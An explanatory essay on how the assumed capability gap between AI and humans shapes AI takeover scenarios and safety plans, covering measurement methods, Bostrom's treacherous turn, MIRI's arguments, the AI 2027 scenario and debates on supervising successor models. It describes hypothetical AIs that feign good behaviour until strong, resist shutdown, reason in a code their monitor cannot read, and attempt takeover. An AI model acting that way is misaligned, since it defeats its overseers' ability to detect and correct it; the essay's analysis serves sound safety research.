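# How the assumed gap between AI and human ability shapes AI risk scenarios and safety plans

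## What a capability margin is and how it is measured

A capability margin is the amount by which an AI system exceeds a stated human baseline at a stated kind of task. The idea matters most in the study of AI risk, where researchers worry that an advanced system might pursue aims its developers never intended or help someone do great harm. They propose that people check the system's work, test it before release, or monitor it while it runs. Both the danger and the value of these precautions depend on how capable the system is compared with the people involved. Some researchers assume near-human AI, which is roughly as capable as skilled professionals at most cognitive work, better at some of it and worse at the rest. Others assume superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many don't say which they assume, although an argument that holds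 for one may fail for the other.

A company might let an AI model write the software that protects the company's computers, on condition that five security engineers read every change before it goes live. This plan is sound if the engineers can follow the model's work. They will miss some flaws, as reviewers do, but they have a fair chance of stopping a bad change. The same procedure no longer works if the model's designs rest on ideas the engineers could not follow in a month of study, because their approval then means only that nothing looked wrong to them.

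The plan could also fail even if the engineers can understand every line, because the model might write fifty thousand lines a day when they can read only five thousand. So one has to know in what respect the AI is "ahead", and of whom.

### What a margin consists of

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of greater-than-human intellect. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding minds or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. The guide gives the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster,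 baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

Speed is the easiest of these to put a number on. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, reproduces Bostrom's examples of a brain emulation on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (The arithmetic holds: eight hours times a million is about 913 years.)

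Adding more minds improves results less reliably than adding speed. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Many minds also have to divide the task and communicate with each other. One commenter on the guide, PhilGoetz, argued from lists of significant advances that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either account, a million copies of a good researcher might not produce a million times as much research.

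The remedy for the five engineers depends on the kind of margin they face. A margin in speed or copies produces a backlog, and the company can slow the model down, hire more readers or check a sample. A margin in quality is harder to repair, because extra hours do not obviously help a reader who lacks the ideas needed to understand the work. Bostrom argued, however, that each form could eventually produce the others, so a system that starts with only a speed advantage might use it to build a system of higher quality.

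A capability margin also depends on breadth. A system that equals the best specialist in each of fifty fields has no margin over those specialists in their own fields, but no single person matches its range. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes such ability as that of a large collection of top experts combined. The same chapter lists advantages that a machine gains with little extra effort once it is competent: it does not tire, it runs faster on more computing power, and copying it also copies its expertise.

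Finally, there are resources, meaning money, computers, access and people who will follow instructions. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for the milestone of AI "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". A commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop, with little money, would not achieve much. The author replied that such an agent would not meet the definition, since strategic ability there includes the means to act. That definition is defensible, but it combines skill with resources. It is better to state them separately, because a company can limit what its AI can spend or reach without changing how skilled it is.

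### Ahead of whom

There is no single human level for AI to reach. Keep the Future Human gives two reasons: people differ enormously at any given task, and a machine's strengths may not match a person's. An author therefore has to pick a human baseline, and the choice can reverse the result. The model in the example might outperform each of the five engineers alone but not the five working together, or the company's whole security department but not all the world's specialists given a year to study the code.

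Even definitions of "superintelligence" differ in this way. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, defines it by comparison with the best individual humans at each task. *Keep the Future Human* reserves the word for AI that outperforms "collective human expertise". A system could meet the first definition years before the second, or meet only the first. A reader who misses the difference will mistakenly think that two authors agree.

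The hardest baseline to establish is people equipped with AI of their own, because it changes with the AI they use. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants to one of two models from the AI company Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had the same kind of people, so the change of model alone shifted the "human plus AI" baseline by that much on this one task.

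Commenters on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* pointed out that if AI tools keep making people more capable, an AI system might never outperform people who use AI, however able it becomes. The author accepted this in principle but put little hope in it, because an AI system could itself use most of the same aids, except brain implants and genetic enhancement. AI assistants also raise the baseline for checking an AI's work only if people can rely on them, but METR's pilot measured how fast a program ran, which anyone can verify with a clock. A plan that relies on "humanity with its trusted AIs" therefore needs a separate argument that those AIs can be trusted.

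### A ladder of definitions

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most explicit attempt to name steps between present systems and superintelligence. Its predecessor, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, used a milestone called the superhuman coder, whose definition separated quality, speed and number of copies. Such a system would be as productive as an AI company whose coders all matched its best one, with each coder working 30 times faster and present in 30 copies. It would therefore have no margin in quality over the best coder but would supply 900 times the coder-hours. The newer definitions drop the multipliers and compare overall productivity or skill instead.

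| Step | Work covered | Human baseline | Margin required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Coding at a leading AI company | Its entire coding staff | None; it replaces them |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research and development | The top human researcher | None; it matches that person's judgement |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research and development | The company's top researcher | Twice the gap between the top and median researcher |
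| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | None; at least as good |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best humans | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |

Three of the five steps require no margin over their baseline, though their names can obscure this. The "superhuman" researcher need only equal the best human in research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, while also automating all the coding. The baseline is also lower than it looks, because it is humans working without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the automated coder as an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,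 2026) forecasts the superhuman AI researcher for 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and describes it as the point where a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers with no AIs. Real research teams do have AIs, so a company could reach either step while its people still contributed to the work.

The last step, superintelligence, does have a margin, equal to twice the gap between the median professional and the best human. If the median professional scores 100 on a test and the best human scores 140, the gap is 40, so superintelligence begins at 140 + 80 = 220.

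Everything depends on the scale, though. Suppose instead that the median professional finishes a job in 100 minutes and the best human in 40. Measured in minutes, the gap is 60, twice that is 120, and a superintelligence would have to finish 80 minutes before it started. Measured in jobs per hour, the median professional manages 0.6 and the best human 1.5, so superintelligence begins at 3.3, or about 18 minutes a job. Measured in ratios, the best human is 2.5 times as fast as the median, and applying that factor twice more gives 6.4 minutes. These are the same two people and the same rule. (Some critics go further and deny that intelligence has any single scale.)

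The AI Futures Project deals with this by measuring in standard deviations. One imagines drawing endless people from the process that produced the human group, as if from parallel Earths, and finds the percentile at which the AI would fall among them. The inverse of the normal distribution then turns the percentile into a distance from the median, written s. The requirement becomes:

s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

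Since the median is zero, the AI must be three times as far from it as the best human. If the scores of 100 and 140 came from an IQ-style scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, about one person in 260 would score as high as the best human, and about one in 1.6 quadrillion would reach 220. If the best human scored 145 instead, the threshold would be 235, which about one person in nine quintillion would reach. Somewhat more than a hundred billion people have ever lived, so no observation could confirm the figures for 220 or 235, which come entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. The method gives the definition a consistent meaning but doesn't make it testable.

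The lower end of the gap has a similar problem, because some professions select so strictly that their median member is already close to the best. If the median were 120 instead of 100, the threshold would drop from 220 to 180, and superintelligence would be easier to reach in the most demanding jobs. The AI Futures Project therefore replaces a profession's actual median with the median it would have if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job.

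### Elo ratings and time horizons

Ordinary test scores measure margins poorly. As the newsletter Understanding AI notes, there is no obvious way to compare scores from different benchmarks, even when everyone knows which benchmark is harder. Two other measures partly avoid this problem by using meaningful units.

An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess, is a score whose differences predict results. If a player trails an opponent by d points, the player's expected score per game, with a win counting one and a draw one half, is:

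E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player rated 200 Elo points below an opponent can expect to take about 24% of the available points in a match. At a gap of 400 the share is about 9%, and at 800 about 1%. Each further 400 Elo points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. The AI Futures Project's rule places a "superintelligent" player above the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If that human gap is 200 Elo points, the best human would still take one point in eleven from the AI. If it is 400, the best human would take about one in a hundred. The same rule therefore implies a more lopsided contest in games where human ability varies more. Elo ratings also require contests with a result, and much of the work that worries safety researchers has no agreed winner.

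A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI model completes 50% of the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt each task, and its length is the typical time taken by those who succeed. The model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has the same general form as the one used in Elo ratings, with the task in place of the opponent.

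A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. The human times come from contractors who are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so someone who already knew it would be quicker.

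Outside analysts have tested how reliable the time horizon estimates are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual contractors would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the level of ability at a given time, but a capability margin depends on the level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and again found the scale problem. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about two minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold gain.

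No point on the time-horizon scale corresponds to being as good as people, either. Lifland and colleagues think it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether it would be finite. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon in the natural sense of the term.

### Uneven abilities

Each of these measures describes one kind of work at a time, and AI ability varies across kinds of work far more than a single number can show. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria that a computer can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own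 figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam is an investor arguing against short forecasts, but a gap in this direction is consistent with METR's finding that its agents did worse on messier tasks.

The unevenness persists within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined coding agents' performance across the company's AI research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), it found that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. METR found a similar split in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*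 (2026), models kept improving fast at work a computer can check. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One system can thus have a large margin in one field and no margin, or a negative one, in another. At the company with five engineers, the same model might write code they cannot keep up with and security plans in which they easily find flaws. But a system can use its strengths to get around a weakness. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade a person to do it.

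## Risk scenarios that assume AI far above every human

The oldest arguments that AI could destroy humanity assume a system far better than every person at every kind of thinking, so they don't consider uneven abilities. This assumption settles many questions in advance. For example, if the model could outwit every engineer alive, there is no need to ask whether the five engineers would catch a malicious change. But only some steps in these arguments depend on so large a gap.

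### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its first well-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could then design an even better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

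The argument depends mostly on defining the machine as far better than every human designer, since such a machine would design better machines than they could. If the machine only matches the best designer, it adds the equivalent of one excellent employee to the industry, or many if it is cheap to copy. Whether that starts an explosion depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability on some scale, and every later redesign adds a fraction r of the previous gain. The total gain is 10 + 10r + 10r² + …, which equals 10/(1 − r) when r is below one. If r is 0.5, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If r is one or more, the total has no limit.

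So an intelligence explosion could still follow from a small starting margin, but whether it does depends on r, which cannot be derived from a definition. Good's word "unquestionably" was therefore too strong.

### Bostrom and the AI that behaves well until it is strong

Good mentioned docility in passing, and Bostrom made it the main problem of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that AI will probably become superintelligent soon after it reaches roughly human level. The leading project could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Its AI would not necessarily use that lead well, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis). Almost any final goal also gives an AI reasons to protect itself, resist changes to the goal and acquire resources, all of which can bring it into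 conflict with people.

The claims about goals don't require AI to be far above humans. A near-human AI could have the wrong aim and could understand that a shutdown would thwart it. A decisive lead does require a large gap, measured against the rest of the world with its own AI. If the front-runner is six months ahead of its nearest rival and takeoff lasts three months, it has a superintelligence three months before the rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts five years, the rival's AI stays six months behind and has much the same abilities throughout. The winning AI ends up equally far above every human in both cases, but only in the first is it also far above its competitors.

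The best-known step in Bostrom's argument is the "treacherous turn". While an AI is weak, behaving well serves its goal whatever the goal is, because its developers would retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaved. An AI with bad aims therefore acts like one with good aims, but only until it is strong enough to win. The developers can learn almost nothing about its aims from its clean record. The record may even improve as the AI gets smarter, because it better understands what they want to see.

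For this deception to work, the AI must understand its own situation, and its examiners must be unable to detect the deception. An AI only slightly ahead of its examiners, or behind them, might attempt the same deception and do it badly. If many such attempts come before the first competent one, developers could learn from them. This step therefore fails, or at least becomes much weaker, when the AI's lead is small.

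### MIRI and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds a much bleaker version of the view. *The Problem*, a 2025 MIRI essay, opens with the claim that human ability is not a limit for AI. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add hardware to an AI far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human head. MIRI infers that AI will not stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. The assumption of a wide gap rests on this inference, which concerns how quickly AI will improve as well as how far it can go. Even if AI can far surpass people, it could still take ten years to do so.

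The essay then argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals. To finish a long task in a world full of surprises, an AI has to keep steering towards the result whatever gets in the way, which MIRI regards as essentially the same as having a goal. The chess program Stockfish already does this in chess games. This argument doesn't require an AI to be far more capable than people, but how dangerous the AI would be does depend on the size of that gap. MIRI grants that an AI's resistance to interference may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than people.

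MIRI says developers cannot choose those goals reliably because they "grow" an AI, adjusting it until its behaviour looks right, and have no way to tell what aims they have produced. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but the result was a taste for sweet food, which served that purpose only until people invented junk food. In one widely used training method, people rate an AI's answers, and MIRI expects this to break down completely once the raters cannot understand the solutions. As with the five engineers' review, this failure requires an AI far more capable than the people checking its work.

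Testing poses another difficulty, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Developers can test an AI only in situations where it could not really take over, and a superintelligence would recognise the difference. They would first use their methods in the real situation when failure was already fatal. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of the difficulties, does not call any of them impossible to solve, but argues that simple, robust solutions tend to come late. Researchers used a fragile component in neural networks for decades before adopting a trivially simple replacement that worked much better. The first critical try would come before that kind of learning had happened.

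The last premise in MIRI's essay before its policy advice is that the AI would win. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. It counts each week of this as two hundred years of scientific progress and compares the contest to a modern army against an eleventh-century one. At ten times human speed, the same nation would do ten years' work in a year, which is a serious advantage but much smaller than the one in the comparison. MIRI also concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, so even the higher figure measures the speed of thinking more than the speed of technological progress. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* allows for another route that would not require such a large advantage, in which minds only mildly beyond human ones might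 find highly destructive ideas.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and they want work towards superintelligence halted worldwide. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. According to Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two thirds of the book retell a story that circulated in blogs and white papers mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI suddenly and rapidly improves itself and its values end up warped beyond recognition.

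The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable, which begins plotting against its makers after they suddenly run it on far more hardware. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought real engineers would add hardware in stages, though he doubted this would save a careless company. He liked the book's explanation of why powerful AI might have the wrong goals, but objected that the argument that AIs will acquire terrible goals and conspire against people is much stronger for wildly intelligent AIs than for ones that are barely superhuman.

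### *AI 2027* as a chain of margins

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming far more capable than humans over two years. The gap grows because each generation of AI at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, helps to make the next.

| Generation | Ability in the story | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Speeds up the company's AI research by about half | People |
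| Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at running experiments, with weaker judgement about which to run | People |
| Agent-3 | Superhuman coder: many fast copies, each matching the best human | People with AI help |
| Agent-4 | Outperforms any human at AI research, at about 50 times human speed | Agent-3 |
| Agent-5 | Far above people in almost every field, politics included | Agent-4, which designed it |

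People can still follow much of what the early agents do. By the time of Agent-4, the AI workforce does about a year of research each week, and the human researchers mostly watch. They rely on Agent-3 to judge whether Agent-4 is trustworthy, but Agent-4 reasons in an internal code that Agent-3 cannot read, and it can make itself look good to Agent-3. Agent-4 has come to care about succeeding at its research and sees the company's rules as a nuisance, so it sets out to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 itself.

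Supervision still partly works at this point. Agent-3 and the safety team collect evidence suggesting that something is wrong, someone leaks it, and a committee has to decide what to do. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China, Agent-5 gains control, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee takes Agent-4 offline and builds systems whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control.

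The decisive break therefore comes between Agent-3 and Agent-4, well before the story's gap in ability is widest, because Agent-3 cannot understand what it is supervising and a one-week pause means losing a year of research. If Agent-4 had been only a little better than Agent-3 and still readable, the evidence might have been stronger and the committee's choice easier. A footnote in AI 2027, however, expresses doubt that anyone would catch Agent-4 at all.

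### Would years of near-human AI change the outcome?

*AI 2027* at least describes the period when AI is near human level, while MIRI's essay barely mentions it. The essay claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it is far better at it than any human. When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that this was false of chess, Go and many other things. A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbole. Go programs had taken about eight years to go from passable play to beating everyone, and chess programs about forty. The defender suggested saying instead that once AI rivals professionals, people usually become unable to compete within a handful of years, and asked whether the essay's main point would still hold with that change.

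Shlegeris answered that the milder sentence "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover". If AI stays near-human for several years, superintelligence arrives in a world that already has near-human AI. The danger will be much more obvious by then. Researchers can study misbehaviour in systems too weak to win, try out remedies and put those systems to work on safety research. Near-human AI would bring dangers of its own, but he expected people to be able to contain them. One of the two Redwood researchers judged that three years of this would make takeover about three times less likely. (How long the period might really last is a separate forecasting question.)

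Both took the risk seriously. Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover at around 35%. Greenblatt thought there was about a 60% chance that, in the vast majority of settings, AIs would not secretly scheme until some time after they outperformed top experts at nearly everything. Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance both that this would hold and that people would successfully hand safety research over to the AIs. Greenblatt felt the situation was more like a coin toss than certain doom.

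One of the essay's editors replied for MIRI that people who count on the near-human period are too confident about how it will go. The editor thought that their proposed ways of surviving that period all looked wild and tended to fail together, so adding up their probabilities overstated the chance of survival. The editor also thought a short introduction had no room to distinguish fast from slow takeoff if both ended the same way. Shlegeris disagreed, comparing this to warning that an enemy will invade the east coast while believing the west coast is equally likely, which describes the danger badly even if the remedy is a bigger army either way.

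Yudkowsky then joined the dispute with an argument meant to hold however fast AI improves. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a later post about the dispute, calls it the "dragon story". A city raises a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Whatever the citizens learn from the baby dragon has to carry over correctly to the adult the first time. This holds whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

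Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk in that step, but denied that the story makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. He thought Yudkowsky was conflating two levels of ability: the level at which AIs begin to plot against people, and the level at which a plot would succeed. If plotting begins far below the level needed to succeed, developers can observe it in weak systems and learn to prevent it. If it begins far above that level, people will for a while have AIs that are more capable than themselves but aren't plotting, and can use their help. Developers face the full problem without warning only if the two levels are close together.

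Another participant offered a better analogy than the dragon, comparing tests of a superintelligence to tests of a satellite that runs one program on the ground and a different one in orbit. Unlike most technology, the participant argued, a superintelligence could tell whether an opportunity to take over was real. Shlegeris largely agreed for cases where the AI is already an adversary, because if it hides its aims until it can win, the absence of trouble before then is not evidence of safety. He hoped that by the time an AI could win, there would be good reasons to believe it was not an adversary.

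Yudkowsky illustrated the pessimistic view with hypothetical numbers. In his example, two dozen things change between the safe stage and the fatal one. Developers notice twelve in advance because weaker systems show early signs of them, and foresee six more by deliberate effort. The other six surprise them. If those surprises make a third of the developers' solutions fail, everyone dies.

A commenter objected that safeguards ought to back each other up. If five safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of still working and all five have to work, the chance of survival is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. If any one is enough, the chance of survival is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or about 99.6%. Both figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. An AI far above its makers would look for a weakness that all five share, and would probably be better at finding one than its makers were. The 99.6% figure therefore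 becomes less believable as the gap in ability grows.

Yudkowsky's central premise still holds after the exchange. The first test against an AI that could win is still a first test, even if it arrives slowly. But he did not show that people would learn too little from earlier tests to pass it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and longtime critic of Yudkowsky, had accepted the first claim and rejected the second years before. In *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between an invented pessimist and optimist, the optimist concedes that the risk is real but asks why anyone is sure it is high. Deep learning works only because what a network learns from its training examples often carries over to new cases.

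In his review of the book a month later, Shlegeris framed the disagreement in terms of the premise needed to get from "superintelligence built today would kill everyone" to "superintelligence will kill everyone." One possible premise is that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, but he thought Yudkowsky and Soares no longer relied on that. The other is that the world will be different but the differences won't matter. He thought they believed this and had written almost nothing to defend it.

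Aaron Scher defended the book in the comments. Scher compared today's alignment research to alchemy, and Redwood's hope to getting from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years with AI assistance. Scher called the idea "only moderately crazy". *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) supports MIRI's proposal to prepare an off switch for AI development, but expresses doubt that alignment is as hard as MIRI claims and that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence as readily.

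Alchemy is a fair reason to fear that the near-human period would be too short or that people would waste it. But it doesn't show that the period is irrelevant, and justifying a probability above 90% requires showing something close to that.

### Small gaps between successive models

*Superintelligence of the gaps*, another LessWrong post, argues against the wide margin on different grounds. Superintelligence has always implied a gap between the newest mind and the best one before it, the post argues, but developers do not have to create one. They can test a model at frequent checkpoints during training and release each one before building anything much better. The post proposes that the most capable AI people already trust should supervise its successor, with far more computing power and other resources than the successor has. It argues that a model slightly smarter than its supervisors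 but with far fewer resources could not overpower them, so developers could try again if it turned out to have bad aims.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, replied that this misunderstands superintelligence, which means surpassing humanity, not humanity plus its other AIs. He argued that weaker AIs strengthen whoever directs them, and that people will direct them only while people are the best strategists. Once an AI is better at strategy than humanity, it can redirect the weaker AIs or switch them off. Many small, reversible steps could still lead to that point.

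The post's author answered that the new AI would be up against AIs nearly as clever as itself that were watching it with suspicion. I think the two positions are mostly compatible because they use different baselines. An AI can be far more capable than every human but only slightly more capable than last month's model. If progress continues, people will still eventually share the world with something that can outplan them, as Nesov argued. The older scenarios also assume that such an AI would be far more capable than everything else around it, which doesn't necessarily follow. If it isn't, people would depend on the previous AIs being loyal as well as clever.

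That loyalty has to pass down a chain. In the author's ideal case, people have ability 1 and can align an AI of ability 1.1, which can align one of 1.21, and so on. After fifty steps, the AI has ability 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the original aims, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For a 99% chance over the whole chain, each handover would need to be about 99.98% reliable. Halving the gap roughly doubles the number of handovers, so it helps only if it more than halves the chance of failure at each one. The author expects to catch and repair failures, which improves these figures, but claims only that the approach might plausibly keep the chance of doom under 25%, and says it would clearly not get it under 1%.

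It is also not obvious how small a gap must be to be safe. Vaniver, commenting on Shlegeris's review, imagined a company that goes from 20,000 chips to 200,000 in one step. If the AI starts to misbehave at 40,000 chips, the company never sees the stage at which the AI misbehaves but can't yet hide it. Doubling the number of chips each time would be safer than multiplying it by ten, but nobody knows whether doubling is cautious enough.

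The post's author thinks small gaps are technically easy but leaves open whether companies will insist on them. Another commenter passed on discouraging evidence from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. In several of the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises, mildly superhuman AIs told their companies' chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The chief executives overruled them because competitors were close behind. How people act when playing chief executives is weak evidence of what real ones would do. The post's author replied that chief executives should not have the power to overrule their safety teams.

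## Risk scenarios that need only a small margin or none

An AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to outthink everyone. A person of ordinary intelligence who controls a country's nuclear arsenal could start a world war. Several scenarios therefore drop the assumption of superintelligence and rely instead on factors such as weak defences, huge numbers of AI copies, or institutions that stop needing people.

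### One dangerous ability may be enough

The nuclear example comes from Kaj Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which looks for alternatives to the story in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. That story has many parts, and critics can reasonably doubt each of them. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* explains that the chapter instead collects paths of the form "A or B or C", any one of which could end badly. Refuting one path doesn't refute the others. However, a long list doesn't prove that the risk is high. Ten independent paths with a 1% chance each give about a 10% chance that at least one happens, but at 0.1% each, that chance is only about 1%.

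Sotala also argues that an AI could be dangerous without the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom's scenario requires. A major strategic advantage is enough to cause a catastrophe, which Sotala defines as serious damage on a global scale with ten million or more deaths. An AI that killed that many people and then lost would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

An AI could gain such an advantage from a single "crucial capability". Sotala's examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. The AI could be mediocre at everything else, so the objection that intelligence has no single scale doesn't remove the danger.

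How good the AI must be at its one dangerous skill depends on the world's defences. A model that finds security flaws about as well as the five engineers might fail against a company that repairs its software promptly, but could do great damage to one that doesn't. The AI's margin should therefore be measured against the defenders, and it can grow because they become careless, even if the AI doesn't change.

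This makes the threshold hard to state. Sotala gives no figure for any of the three capabilities and says the list is incomplete. The argument also risks being circular, because a "crucial" capability is defined as one that suffices for disaster. It shows that disaster doesn't strictly require superintelligence, but it can't be used to work out how far below superintelligence the danger begins.

### Why a weak AI might act early

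Bostrom's treacherous turn assumes that a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) can safely wait. Sotala points out that waiting is risky if other AIs exist. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing power today, and another year of preparation would raise that to 60%. If there is a 90% chance that a rival moves first during the year, waiting gives it only a 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, chance, so it does better to act now even though it will probably fail.

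An AI might only want to act more freely or protect itself from stronger AIs, not rule the world. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build systems of modest ability, and some of these systems attack because they expect a more capable rival to appear. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

Premature attempts by weak systems are partly good news for developers, because they are the kind of early evidence that Shlegeris hoped people could learn from before facing a stronger AI. But a failed attempt could still kill millions. Sotala adds that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next uncontrolled AI does more damage.

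An AI also doesn't have to escape to gain power. Its owners might free it or put it in charge of a company for profit, on principle, or because they trust it. It could be in control even while formally confined, if its advice had never been wrong and no employee would risk their job by ignoring it.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

AIs that are no smarter than humans could make up for it in numbers. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first one already has enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

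The calculation uses FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ FLOP to train the system and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could instead supply

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ copy-years,

or about 320 million copies working for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running themselves more cheaply. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly bring their number into the billions.

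The result depends heavily on its inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 32 million of them. Karnofsky took the inputs from an earlier report on how much computing power human-level AI would need, and chose figures that fit its arrival around 2036. The report's central estimates give a larger population, but at a later date.

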